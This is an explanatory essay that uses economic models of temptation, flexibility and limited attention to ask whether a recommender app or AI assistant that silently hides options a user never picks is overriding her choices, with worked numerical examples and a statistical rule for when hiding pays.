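# Whether hiding options a user never picks overrides that user's choices

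## The question and the notions it needs

Recommender systems and AI assistants select what a user sees, and a system that records her behaviour may leave out the options she never picks. Some economic models of temptation offer a reason to do this. In these models, having to resist a tempting option makes a person worse off, so removing one she always resists can benefit her without changing what she picks. Economists built the models to explain why people restrict their own choices. It is a further question whether a system that restricts them for her, based on her record, overrides her choices if none of her picks change.

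Suppose that each evening a reading app offers its user a long article and a clip that starts playing by itself. Picking the clip means staying to watch it. She always picks the article. After some months the app stops showing the clip. She still reads an article every evening, so the app's record of her behaviour looks the same as before. What, if anything, has the app done to her?

### Options, menus and picks

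An *option* is anything a person could pick, such as an item in a feed, a product, a dish, or an answer in an assistant's list. A *menu* is the set of options she can pick from at a given moment, and her *pick* is the option she takes from it. The user of the reading app began with a menu of two options, and if she can no longer get to the clip at all, her menu now has one.

The word "menu" here is close to its everyday sense. Dean (2017) points out in *Preference for Commitment*, a set of lecture slides on behavioural economics, that a person choosing between two restaurants is choosing between two lists of dishes, one of which she will later order from. Kreps (1979) introduced this two-step decision to economic theory in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, which studies how people choose among "opportunity sets", collections from which they will later take a single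 object.

Choosing a menu is different from picking an option from it. Suppose that on a Sunday morning, with no clip on the screen, the user opens the app's settings and asks for a version without clips. She has chosen one menu over another, which shows a *menu preference*, a ranking of whole menus that a person makes before she picks from any of them. According to Dean's account of the theory, temptation affects people when they choose from a menu but not when they choose between menus. Her Sunday request therefore provides information about what she wants for her evenings that her picks on those evenings may not.

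*Temptation* (Lipman and Pesendorfer 2011), a survey of these models, illustrates the point with a diner who struggles to limit his calories. At the table he always orders the heavy meal, just as a man who simply enjoys heavy meals would. Only their choice of restaurant distinguishes them, because the struggling diner avoids places that serve such food. The reading app presents the same difficulty when a user resists temptation. A user who feels no pull from the clip and one who has to fight it off every evening both pick the article, so their picks don't show which of them is tempted.

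Some people remove options from their own menus. Dean (2022), in *Temptation and Self Control*, lists a gambler who asks a casino to ban him, a dieter who refuses to have chocolate in the house, and a drinker who asks for a drug that will make him violently ill if he drinks. (The drug punishes drinking rather than removing the option, but the purpose is the same.) Dean regards such acts as better evidence of a self-control problem than a person's remark that she would like to stop, since such remarks are easy to make. But a person can take these steps only if she foresees the problem.

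People also want the reverse, a *preference for flexibility*, which is the wish to keep an option available because one may want it later. In Dean's example, a person must choose now between a menu of cocoa, a menu of lemonade and a menu of both, and will pick her drink in six months. Cocoa is worth 3 to her on a windy day and 1 on a sunny day, while lemonade is worth 1 on a windy day and 2 on a sunny day. If wind and sun are equally likely, cocoa alone is worth 2 on average and lemonade alone 1.5. The menu of both is worth 2.5 because she can pick after she sees the weather. Kreps showed that choices of this sort can be represented as if the person were uncertain about her own future tastes. The user of the reading app might have the same preference. She has picked the article every evening so far, but would still like the clip to be there on an evening when she is too tired to read.

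### Two accounts of self-control trouble

Economists have two main accounts of why someone might want the clip gone, and the accounts differ on whether an option she never picks can matter to her.

The more familiar account is *present bias*, the extra weight people give to immediate rewards and costs. A person with this bias may pick what she earlier planned to avoid. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Asked in February, virtually everyone would prefer the seven hours. When April 1 arrives, most people are apt to put the work off and accept the extra hour. In the reading app, the clip is enjoyable immediately, while much of the article's benefit may come later, so a user who planned on Sunday to read the article may watch the clip instead on Tuesday.

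O'Donoghue and Rabin divide people with present bias into the "sophisticated", who foresee their later behaviour, and the "naive", who expect to act tomorrow as they would wish today. Only sophisticated people would want a smaller menu, because naive people see nothing to guard against. But under present bias, a smaller menu has value only if it changes what the user picks, since her welfare depends on what she ends up reading or watching and not on the options she passed over. So a present-biased user who always picks the article anyway, and can count on doing so, gains nothing when the clip disappears.

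On the other account, resisting temptation makes a person worse off even when she succeeds. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) introduce this idea in *Temptation and Self-Control* with a woman deciding about lunch. In the morning, when she is not hungry, she prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger. At lunchtime she craves the hamburger. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or she can go to one that serves both dishes and resist the hamburger. If she resists, she eats the vegetarian dish either way, but she is worse off at the second restaurant because she had to resist. She may still need some self-control at the vegetarian restaurant, since it may serve an unhealthy dessert.

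This story uses two measures of an option. Its *commitment utility* is how good it is for the person when it is the only option available, which is how the woman judges the dishes in the morning. Its *temptation utility* is how strongly it tempts her when she picks. The *temptation cost* is the welfare she loses by resisting. It equals the highest temptation utility on the menu minus the temptation utility of the option she picks, so it is zero if she picks the most tempting option. Gul and Pesendorfer combine the two utilities in one formula for the value of a menu, and from it they derive both her choice of restaurant and her order at the table.

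Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, uses the term *self-control type* for a person who prefers to have the tempting option removed although she expects to resist it. The two accounts differ about this type. Toussaert's public policy example is a ban on smoking in public places. Both accounts predict that the ban will help smokers who are trying to quit. Only the account with a temptation cost predicts that it can also help former smokers who would have stayed off cigarettes anyway, because they no longer have to resist temptation.

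For the reading app, the possibilities look like this:

| The user | What she expects to pick when the app offers both | How she ranks the menus | What she gains if the clip goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels no temptation | Article | Article alone and both together tie; clip alone comes last | Nothing |
| Has present bias and expects to give in | Clip | Article alone comes first; both together and clip alone tie | She reads the article instead |
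| Has present bias and expects to resist | Article | Article alone and both together tie; clip alone comes last | Nothing |
| Is a self-control type | Article | Article alone, then both together, then clip alone | She reads the article as before, without the effort |
| Has a preference for flexibility | Either, depending on the evening | Both together comes first | Nothing, and she loses the evenings on which she would have wanted the clip |

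Only the self-control type gains from losing an option she would never have picked. The last row needs a caution because, as Toussaert points out, Gul and Pesendorfer's assumptions rule out a strict preference for flexibility, which means preferring to have both options over having either one alone. A real user may well be a mix of types, glad on most evenings that the clip is gone but sorry on a few.

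### Ranking lower, hiding and removing

"The app stops showing the clip" could describe several different things. The mildest is ranking the clip lower in the feed, which strictly doesn't fit the description because the user can still scroll to it. *Hiding* an option means leaving it out of what the user is shown, whether or not she can still reach it another way, such as by searching. *Removal* makes the option unreachable for her, so a removed option is also hidden.

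Social media companies already work with differences of this kind, though for another purpose. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, documents how platforms limit the circulation of posts they consider bad but not quite bad enough to delete. When YouTube announced such a policy in January 2019, it said the change would affect only recommendations. The videos stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. Reddit's "quarantine" of a forum is stricter. Users who do not already subscribe will not find the forum's posts on the front page or in Reddit's search results, although they can still reach the forum if they look for it. Gillespie calls these practices "reduction", a word that covers both ranking lower and hiding. A companion essay, *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, mentions the two together, describing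 how platforms demote a post in their rankings and recommendations or exclude it from them.

The comparison with the reading app is limited. YouTube and Reddit acted because they judged the content harmful or misleading for people in general. The app acts on an inference about one user, drawn from what she picks, and doesn't depend on any objection to the clip itself.

Hiding that leaves another route to the option also fits awkwardly with the economic models. In Gul and Pesendorfer's story, the hamburger is either on the menu or off it. A hidden clip that the user could still find by searching remains on her menu by the definition above, because she can still pick it. Whether it still tempts her depends on attention and memory, which the definition does not cover. An *exposure* is an occasion on which the app shows her an option and she could pick it. Hiding the clip certainly ends her exposures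 to it, whereas ranking it lower makes them rarer. Without exposures, there is no new evidence of what she would do if she saw the clip.

Hiding also differs by who starts it. *User-initiated hiding* is hiding that the user asked for, as in the Sunday request for an app without clips. *Assistant-initiated hiding* is hiding that the system starts based on its own inference about the user. "Assistant" here includes reading apps and shop recommenders as well as conversational assistants. Both kinds of hiding can remove the same clip and leave the user reading the same articles, but they differ in whether the user or the app chose the smaller menu.

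Actual products do not always fit this division. In July 2021 Instagram introduced a control over "sensitive" content in its recommendations, with settings to allow it, limit it, or limit it even more. The company presented the control as a way of giving users more say. But "limit" was the default, and Gillespie observes that its presence revealed that Instagram was already reducing such content. A user who switches to the strictest setting has asked for the additional hiding, but one who never opens the settings page has asked for none, and a platform-wide rule determines what she misses, rather than an inference about her. Such a default is neither user-initiated nor assistant-initiated as defined here, even though the user could change it.

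### Two claims about the same event

Now suppose the hiding was assistant-initiated. The app detected that she never picked the clip and stopped showing it without notifying her. Two claims about this case each sound right on their own.

One view is that the app has overridden nothing, because her picks are unchanged. She wanted to read articles and she reads them. On this view, overriding a choice means replacing the outcome the person chose with another, and that did not happen on any evening. If she is a self-control type, reading the article even takes less self-control than before.

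The other complaint is that the app took away an option without asking her, when it was up to her which options to keep. The fact that she had never picked the clip doesn't answer this complaint, just as it wouldn't if the app had removed an article she hadn't got round to reading. The complaint is easiest to make when the app has removed the clip completely. If she could still find it by searching, the person making the complaint also has to argue that an option is in practice lost to her when she no longer sees it and doesn't know to look for it.

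The people who make these claims can agree on every fact of the case, including what she picked, what the app did, even whether she is better off. They disagree about whether a person's choices are only her picks or also include the menu she picks from. Theories of freedom divide over the same question.

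## How an option that is never picked can lower welfare

That dispute doesn't settle whether the app helped its user. According to Gul and Pesendorfer, this depends on her temptation cost, and their model gives an exact way to calculate it.

### The formula and a worked case

Gul and Pesendorfer write the value of a menu A as

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over all the options in A, u is commitment utility and v is temptation utility. The first maximum finds the option with the highest sum of the two utilities, which is the one the person picks. The second finds the most tempting option on the menu, whether or not she picks it. On a menu with a single option, v enters once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels out, so the menu is worth just u.

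*Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) rearranges the formula to make it easier to read. Each option's score is its u minus the temptation cost of picking it. The person picks the option with the highest score, and that score is the value of the menu.

Suppose the article has u = 10 and v = 1 for the reading app's user, and the clip has u = 4 and v = 6. She picks the article because its sum is 11 and the clip's is 10. The clip is more tempting, so the menu with both is worth 11 − 6 = 5. The article alone is worth 10, and the clip alone is worth 4. If the app removes the clip, the value of her menu rises from 5 to 10, even though she reads the same article either way.

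These numbers have no natural unit, but the gain can still be measured because Gul and Pesendorfer define the model over lotteries as well as sure outcomes. Suppose the user can choose on Sunday between the menu of both and a lottery that commits her to the article with probability 1/6 and to the clip with probability 5/6. The lottery is worth 10/6 + 20/6 = 5, the same as the menu, so she should be indifferent. Resisting the clip therefore lowers her welfare by five-sixths of the difference in value between being committed to the article and being committed to the clip, whatever scale is used.

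Whether she resists at all also depends on the size of the self-control cost. If the clip's temptation utility were 8, its commitment and temptation utilities would sum to 12 and she would watch it. The menu of both would then be worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as the clip alone. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, distinguish the possible cases for such a pair. If the better option is at least as tempting, there is no conflict or cost. If the worse option is more tempting, she resists it only if the cost of resisting is smaller than the difference in commitment utility, which here is 6. Removing an option she resists can therefore never gain her more than this difference, which is the gain from removing an option she would give in to.

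### Set Betweenness

Gul and Pesendorfer started from conditions on how a person ranks menus, and proved that her ranking meets them exactly when some u and v represent it through this formula. Three of the conditions adapt the usual assumptions about choice under risk. She can rank any two menus, her ranking has no cycles or sudden jumps, and mixing two menus with the same third menu in the same proportions does not reverse their order.

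The fourth condition, *Set Betweenness*, is the one that allows for temptation. It requires that if a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. A person who feels no temptation would be indifferent between A and the combined menu, since she would pick the best option from either menu and ignore the rest. Set Betweenness also allows the combined menu to be worse than A.

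The condition follows from two assumptions about temptation. An option she doesn't pick cannot make her better off, and options can be ranked by how tempting they are, with only the most tempting one on the menu affecting her. If her pick from the combined menu of A and B comes from A, she could have made the same pick from A alone with no more temptation, so A is at least as good as the combined menu. If the most tempting option comes from B, she can still pick anything she would have picked from B, with the same temptation, so the combined menu is at least as good as B. The reading app fits this pattern, with 10 for the article alone, 5 for both and 4 for the clip alone.

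Gul and Pesendorfer use the formula to derive a result that applies directly to the app's user. A person exercises self-control at a menu if and only if there is a smaller menu that she prefers and from which she would make the same pick. Equivalently, none of the options she would be willing to pick is among the most tempting ones on the menu. In the model, exercising self-control therefore always means that she would benefit from losing some options she never picks.

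The argument depends on its assumptions about temptation, and Gul and Pesendorfer name situations in which one of them, Set Betweenness, fails. Temptations might add up, so that two menus combined are harder to face than either one alone. A person might also not know in advance what will tempt her. Gul and Pesendorfer set these cases aside to stay close to the standard model.

### Why the gain leaves no trace in her picks

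A second user has u = 11 for the article, u = 10 for the clip, and no temptation utility for either. Her sums are 11 and 10, the same as the first user's, so she also picks the article every evening. But the menu of both is worth 11 to her, the same as the article alone, so removing the clip gains her nothing.

The app cannot tell the two users apart, because picks depend only on the sum u + v. If the article's sum is 1 higher than the clip's, the temptation cost equals the difference in commitment utility minus 1, or zero if that is negative. A difference of 6 gives a cost of 5, and a difference of 51 would give a cost of 50 with the same picks. The record of picks therefore puts no upper limit on how much removing the clip might raise welfare. Dekel and Lipman (2012) note in a footnote to *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* that, for any u one assumes, one can adjust v so that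 the picks stay the same.

More data of the same kind would not help. Suppose the app varied its menus at random for a year, showing the clip on only some evenings, alongside hundreds of different items. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions, the user would always pick the option with the highest sum, and the sums do not depend on the menu, so her choices would look like those of an ordinary person with stable tastes.

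This depends on how temptation costs build up. Dekel and Lipman discuss a variant, which they credit to Noor and Takeoka among others, in which the temptation cost is multiplied by a factor that grows with the temptation utility of the most tempting option. Suppose the app also offers a game with u = 0 and v = 8, and that the factor is 1.5 when the game is on the menu and 1 when only the article and the clip are. With the game on the menu, the article yields 10 − 10.5 = −0.5, the clip yields 4 − 3 = 1, and the game yields 0, so she watches the clip. Without the game, the article yields 5 and the clip yields 4, so she reads the article. Removing the game changes her choice even though she never picked it. In this variant, an app that varied its menus might find evidence of temptation in picks alone, but it could no longer be sure that removing an unpicked option would leave her picks unchanged.

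### Users who resist and gain nothing

A user with present bias can produce the same record. Suppose the article is worth 10 to her later, the clip is worth 4 immediately, and in the evening she counts delayed benefits at half their value. She picks the article, because it counts as 5 against the clip's 4. Judged from Sunday, she gets 10 whether or not the clip is on the menu, so removing the clip gains her nothing. If she counted delayed benefits at a third of their value, she would watch the clip, and removing it would gain her 6 by changing her pick.

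Gul and Pesendorfer connect this account to their own. As v is multiplied by larger and larger numbers while u stays fixed, resisting temptation lowers welfare more and more, and in the limit the person always picks the most tempting option. This limit is the model of changing tastes that the economist Robert Strotz published in 1955, which later work on present bias draws on. A person in Strotz's model who picks the article must find it at least as tempting as anything else on the menu, so she has no temptation to resist, and the other options do not lower her welfare.

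Resisting a real temptation might also leave a user no worse off. Dean describes an alternative model by Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren, in which a person has a fixed stock of willpower and picks the best option she has enough willpower to choose. In the first user's case, the article requires 5. If she has 5 or more, she reads it, and the menu of both is worth the full 10. If she has less, she watches the clip and gets 4. Dean introduces the model because Gul and Pesendorfer's formula cannot represent two people with the same goals and temptations but different amounts of willpower. It matters here because it allows a user to struggle against the clip every evening without being worse off for having it on the menu, whereas in the formula the struggle itself lowers her welfare.

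Gul and Pesendorfer's 2002 paper gives two economic cases outside the laboratory in which people could benefit from losing options they would not have used. The first is a small compulsory pension. The government takes some of a young person's income and returns it later without interest, and she still saves a little on her own. Since she was free to save less and didn't, the scheme does not force her to save more than she wants. Someone with present bias would only lose the interest she would have earned, but someone with a temptation cost would also benefit, because the scheme reduces the amount she could spend now. If interest rates are low enough, this benefit outweighs the loss. This is a prediction of their model, and they offer no evidence that pension schemes have this effect.

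Gul and Pesendorfer's other case refers to evidence about which assets people hold. In their model, having to resist temptation makes people worse off, so they should be willing to hold both assets they can spend and assets they can't, and to pay extra for the second kind because it leaves them less to resist. In the present-bias model, a person who holds any spendable assets gets no commitment from the rest at the margin, so she should hold only one kind. People who own houses or retirement accounts usually have bank accounts too. Gul and Pesendorfer count this in favour of their model, provided people use houses and retirement accounts to commit themselves. But people also buy houses to live in, which would explain the pattern without temptation.

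### Removing more than one option

If the app also offers a quiz with u = 3 and v = 5, the user never picks it, because its sum is only 8. The menu of all three options is worth 11 − 6 = 5, the same as without the quiz.

| What the app removes | What remains | Value of the menu | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Article, clip, quiz | 11 − 6 = 5 | – |
| The quiz | Article, clip | 11 − 6 = 5 | 0 |
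| The clip | Article, quiz | 11 − 5 = 6 | 1 |
| The clip and the quiz | Article | 11 − 1 = 10 | 5 |

Removing only the quiz does nothing because the clip is still the most tempting option, and only the most tempting option lowers welfare. Removing only the clip does little because the quiz then becomes the most tempting option. Most of the benefit comes from the second removal, whichever option is removed first. If a feed had a hundred equally tempting clips, removing ninety-nine would not help.

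The formula therefore gives no reason to keep options she does not pick, since it assumes they can never help her. It implies that no menu is better for her than one containing only the option with the highest commitment utility. An app designed on that principle would show its user a single article. This result follows from the model's omission of any preference for flexibility and is not a finding about readers.

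Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini challenge the claim that only the worst temptation matters. They imagine a dieter who wants to eat broccoli but is tempted by chocolate cake and potato chips. It seems natural for her to prefer broccoli with one snack to broccoli with both, but Set Betweenness rules this out when the two one-snack menus are equally good. The paper gives two reasons why having both snacks could be worse. She may not know whether she will crave something sweet or something salty, so a menu with both is more likely to include a snack she can't resist. And even if she resists, resisting two snacks may take more effort than resisting one.

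Dekel and colleagues show how to model the first reason. In their example, the chips tempt her strongly half the time and the cake the other half. Broccoli alone is then worth 3, broccoli with either snack 1.5, and all three together 0. Removing one snack from the full menu gains 1.5, and removing the other gains another 1.5. Under these assumptions, a user could get half the benefit by giving up only one of the snacks that tempt her. How much an app would have to remove therefore depends on whether temptations compete or accumulate, and the formula assumes one or the other.

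### A user who sometimes gives in

Picks cannot identify the self-control type, and Dekel and Lipman show that menu preferences alone cannot either. Menu preferences do narrow the possibilities, since someone who asks on Sunday for a version without clips is plainly not the user who likes both and feels no pull.

Dekel and Lipman instead describe a person who doesn't know in advance how strong the temptation will be. When the evening comes, she does whatever she feels like, so she never has to exert self-control. They call the model "random Strotz" because it adds uncertainty to Strotz's account of changing tastes, though *random indulgence* is a plainer name. They prove that anyone who fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula ranks menus exactly as some person of this kind would.

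The proof shows how to construct her. Each evening she picks the option with the highest value of v + A × u, where A is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A high A means a weak temptation that evening. With the numbers from the reading app, the article scores 1 + 10A and the clip scores 6 + 4A, so she picks the article only if A is greater than 5/6. She therefore gives in with probability 5/6 and reads with probability 1/6. The menu of both is worth (5/6 × 4) + (1/6 × 10) = 5 to her, the same as to the user who always resists.

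The match also holds when the menu changes. With only the article and the quiz available, the user who indulges at random takes the quiz with probability 4/7, and the menu is worth (4/7 × 3) + (3/7 × 10) = 6, which again agrees with the formula. Asking her which menu she prefers would not distinguish her from the self-control type, but observing her picks would, since she watches the clip on five evenings out of six.

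| User | Article alone | Both | Clip alone | Pick from both | Gain if the clip goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always resists, at a cost | 10 | 5 | 4 | Article | 5 |
| Feels no temptation | 11 | 11 | 10 | Article | 0 |
| Has present bias but reads anyway | 10 | 10 | 4 | Article | 0 |
| Indulges at random | 10 | 5 | 4 | Clip, on 5 evenings in 6 | 5 |

Three of these users have the same picks, and two have the same menu values. Only the combination of a wish to have the clip removed and a record of never picking it points to the self-control type. Dekel and Lipman state a more general result about two people who make the same picks and rank single options alike, one with temptation costs and one who indulges at random. The person with temptation costs has the stronger desire for commitment, because she wants to avoid the effort of resisting as well as the lapses. Toussaert's experiment similarly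 paired people's rankings of menus with what they did when faced with the temptation.

A user's request and her picks together identify the self-control type only if she foresees her own behaviour. She may ask the app to remove the clip because she expects to watch it, but then read every evening even though the app keeps it. Her request and picks would look just like those of the self-control type, so an investigator would also have to ask what she expected to do.

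Underestimating temptation can do real harm. Dean gives the case of a dieter who signs a contract to pay $2 if she eats a burger, believing the penalty will be enough to keep her on salad. The burger tempts her more than she expected, so she eats it and pays the fine, which leaves her worse off than if she had signed nothing. Removing the burger would at least have spared her the fine.

Lipman and Pesendorfer also describe what they call self-deception. A person always takes the tempting option but still prefers a menu that also contains the better one, because she believes she might pick it. In the reading app, this is a user who watches clips every night but wants the articles kept. Gul and Pesendorfer's model cannot represent her, because in it an unpicked option never adds value. An app that hid every option she never picked would hide the articles too.

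### One person or several selves

People who agree on what a user would pick from every menu can still disagree about whether removing an option is good for her. Suppose she gives in and watches the clip when it is available, but reads when it is removed. In Strotz's model, the user on Sunday and the user on Tuesday evening have different preferences, and economists often describe them as separate "selves". Removing the clip pleases the Sunday self but frustrates the Tuesday self. Gul and Pesendorfer point out in their 2001 paper that if an improvement has to make every self better off, removing an option can never be a clear improvement.

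They avoid the conflict by treating her as one person whose preferences do not change. She cares about both what she picks and the menu she picks it from. She would rather not have the clip on the menu, but when it is there she would rather watch it than resist it. These attitudes are consistent, so removing a temptation she judged undesirable beforehand leaves her unambiguously better off. Yet they also say that a person who never resists behaves exactly as Strotz's model predicts. For her, at least, no observation could decide between the two verdicts. To choose between them, one must first decide whether the Tuesday evening user's frustration counts separately.

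The self-control type raises less difficulty on this point. She reads whether or not the other option is hidden, and on both Sunday and Tuesday she would prefer to read without the struggle, so hiding the option doesn't deprive her later self of something it wanted.

Many economists who work on present bias settle the conflict in favour of the earlier self. Gul and Pesendorfer object to that as well, and their 2002 paper uses cigarette taxes as an example. Gruber and Kőszegi calculated that high taxes would make smokers better off, judged by the preferences they had at the outset. But smokers asked today might vote against the tax, and Gul and Pesendorfer remark that the self who benefits is "long dead". Requiring every self to gain would err the other way, by blocking restrictions that a person asks for in advance. Gul and Pesendorfer insist that a policy makes someone better off only if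 she is willing to choose it.

On that standard, it matters when the user is asked. On Sunday, she can still choose to avoid the coming week's temptation. On Tuesday evening, with the clip already in front of her, she is in effect choosing from the larger menu, and removing the clip then is too late to save her that evening's effort of resisting it. An app also cannot use Gul and Pesendorfer's model to claim that removing an option benefits a user who would refuse the removal if asked in advance and understanding the question, because her refusal would mean the app has got her utilities wrong.

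### Whether a choice of menu can be free of temptation

All of this assumes that at some moment, like Sunday morning, she can rank menus without feeling tempted. Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, doubts that such a moment always exists. In his example, a dieter chooses between a restaurant that serves only salad and one that also serves burgers. If the thought of tonight's burger already tempts him, he may choose the second restaurant even though he knows the first would be wiser. He then shows no preference for commitment, which was supposed to be the evidence that he is tempted. Noor thinks this may be why so many alcoholics and heroin users who say they want treatment don't take disulfiram and naltrexone, the drugs that would help them stick to it.

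An observer who sees the dieter walk into the burger restaurant can't tell whether he feels no temptation or so much that it influenced his choice of restaurant. Noor's deeper objection is that the ranking from which Gul and Pesendorfer derive u and v may not be observable. In *Temptation and Revealed Preference*, Noor (2011) develops a full model of a person whose ranking of menus is itself subject to temptation.

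In the 2005 version, a person choosing a menu for later values it at its true value plus some fraction of the temptation utility of its most tempting option. The fraction is below one because temptations are easier to resist from a distance. Suppose it is 0.9 when the user makes her Sunday request. The article alone then scores 10 + 0.9 = 10.9, and the menu of both scores 5 + 5.4 = 10.4. She still asks for the clip to be removed, but the margin has shrunk from 5 to 0.5, and the bother of finding the right setting could be enough to stop her. With these numbers, no fraction below one would reverse her ranking, but the ranking can reverse for a user who would give in. If the clip's temptation utility is 8, as in the earlier example, the menu of both scores 4 + 7.2 = 11.2 against 10.9, so she keeps the clip even though she would be better off without it. So if Noor is right, a request made despite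 the temptation is still good evidence that the clip does harm, but the absence of a request is weak evidence that it does none.

Noor proposes to infer what people really judge best from their choices about the distant future. In typical experiments, subjects prefer $20 now to $30 in a month, but prefer $30 in two months to $20 in one. He takes this to mean that the earlier payment becomes less tempting as both payments move further away, and he defines a person's considered ranking as the one her choices approach as the delay grows. For the reading app, that would mean asking the user what she wants the screen to show months from now.

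This method makes an assumption of its own, that her tastes would otherwise stay the same over time. Lipman and Pesendorfer report that Noor himself later argued there are good reasons why they may not. A person who wants articles for next spring and clips for tonight may be resisting a temptation in the first answer, or she may just expect to have more energy in the spring.

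## What a record of never picking an option shows

Noor's method, like most of the theory so far, needs a user's answers about menus. An app that hides things on its own inference usually has only a log, which might record that it showed the clip on sixty evenings and she never picked it.

At least four kinds of user could have left this log. One found the clip tempting and resisted it, and she is the only one who gains if the app hides it. Another is keeping it for an evening when she will want it, so she loses something. A third noticed the clip and did not care for it, so hiding it changes nothing for her. The fourth never noticed it and might have liked it, in which case the app should have made it more prominent.

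### Options the user never noticed

In standard economic theory, a person who picks an article when a clip is also available prefers the article. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) object in *Revealed Attention* that this assumes she considered the clip. Someone using a search engine may pick the best item on the first page of results without seeing the one she would like most on the second page.

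Their model has two steps. Facing a menu S, a person first notices some of the options, which form her consideration set Γ(S), and then picks the one she likes best among those. Without some restriction on what she notices, any pick would fit any preference, since one could always claim that she overlooked everything else. So they add one condition:

if x is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S without x) = Γ(S)

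Removing an option she has not noticed doesn't change what she notices. A consideration set that behaves this way is called an *attention filter*. Looking only at the three cheapest suppliers satisfies this condition, and so does looking only at the first page of results. Economists still use the concept (e.g. Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025).

Suppose a person picks x from a menu but picks something else once y is removed. Under the condition, what she notices must have changed, so she must have noticed y. Since she picked x with y in view, she prefers x to y. Evidence about an unpicked option therefore comes from removals that change the pick. This inference isn't available when the pick stays the same, as it does for the user of the reading app. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that if a person's picks are perfectly consistent, we can't tell from them whether she considered everything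 and took what she liked best or considered only what she took.

A supermarket example in the same paper shows how badly a record of never picking an option can mislead. The shop sells four products, x, y, z and t, in two aisles that hold two products each. A customer likes t best, then x, z and y, but she only walks down the first aisle. The shop puts y and z there whenever it has them, and x is too bulky to share an aisle with y. She therefore never buys x while y is in stock, and she buys y when only x and y are left. She prefers x to y, but a rule that the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had proposed would rank y as better for her, because she sometimes picks y over x and never the reverse.

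When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and she switches from z to x, so she must have preferred z to y. When z sells out too, t moves up and she switches from x to t, so she must have preferred x to z. She therefore prefers x to y, even though she never bought x when y was available.

Before she scrolls, a user sees only the top of a feed. If an item appears further down on sixty evenings, the app's log of what it sent to her phone will have sixty entries for that item, but she may never have seen it. Apps can collect better evidence by recording how far she scrolled. Masatlioglu and colleagues likewise suggest adding evidence from eye-tracking or the tracking systems of online shops. Such evidence would remove most doubt about whether she noticed a clip that plays automatically, though such a clip is hard to miss anyway. It would matter more for an item she has to read for a moment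 before she can tell what it is.

For *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (2018), Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people online, varying which options each person saw. To understand the options, people had to do a small mental task, which the researchers set at three levels of difficulty. They estimated that 24% of people at the hardest level may have picked something worse than the best available option because they did not consider everything, compared with 17% at the middle level and 4% at the easiest. They got these figures by fitting a model of attention, not by counting mistakes. Still, the data were consistent with people wanting the same things at all three levels and differing only in what they considered, so difficulty alone could leave a good option unpicked.

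### Options the user is keeping for later

Even if the app knows that the user saw the clip every time, it cannot tell from her picks whether she doesn't care for the clip or is resisting it, because under Gul and Pesendorfer's formula picks depend only on the sum u + v. A user who is saving the clip for later is easier to detect, because she will eventually pick it.

Kreps gives the standard model of such a user. In it, a menu is always at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and two menus combined can be better than either one alone. One can write the value of a menu A as

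V(A) = Σ π(s) × max U(x, s)

where s stands for a mood or circumstance she might be in when she picks, π(s) is the probability she gives it, and the maximum is the value of the best option in A under that circumstance. Say that on most evenings the article is worth 10 to her and the clip 4, but that on one evening in twenty she is too tired to concentrate, and then the article is worth 2 and the clip 8. The menu of both is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9. The article alone is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6. Keeping the clip is therefore worth 0.3 an evening to her, averaged over all evenings, including the many on which she ignores it.

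In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, an option a person leaves unpicked can never help her, whereas in Kreps's model, an extra option can never hurt her.

The 0.3 combines how often she will want the clip with how much she will mind if it is missing. The figure would be the same if one evening in ten were a tired one and half as much were at stake. Sadowski notes in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (2009) that, in models in Kreps's tradition, a ranking of menus alone is not enough to separate the two quantities. He proposes observing how the ranking changes with information about the person's circumstances. Ahn and Sarver (2021) instead combine rankings of menus with later picks, and prove that together these identify both the probabilities and the stakes, provided the person foresees her own picks correctly. They also describe a person who completely overlooks some of the circumstances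 she will face. A user who agrees on Sunday to lose the clip might be like this if she never thought of the tired evenings.

### "Never" as a statistical claim

An app with only a log of picks can still estimate an upper limit on how often she will want the clip. Suppose she has the same chance p of picking it on each exposure, and one evening doesn't affect the next. The chance of no picks in n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If p were any higher, n exposures would pass without a pick less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

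After sixty exposures without a pick, the bound is therefore about 5%. Sixty evenings are too few to rule out that she wants the clip on one evening in twenty, but the same record also fits a user who will never want it. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 exposures, or more than eight years of evenings.

The count n should include only the evenings when she noticed the clip. If she noticed it on half of the sixty evenings, the bound doubles to 10%. The recorded evenings also have to resemble future ones. Sixty evenings in a quiet summer are weak evidence about a week in December when she is ill, and a formula that assumes a constant p can't correct for that difference.

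### When hiding pays

The bound on p leads to a rule for when hiding is worthwhile. Let c be the temptation cost that hiding the option would save her, p the chance that she wants it on a given occasion, and L the welfare she loses if she wants it and it isn't there. With probability 1 − p hiding saves her c, and with probability p it loses her L. On average she gains

c(1 − p) − pL

so hiding pays only if c(1 − p) is greater than pL. Dividing by p turns this into the largest loss that hiding can tolerate, which is c(1 − p)/p.

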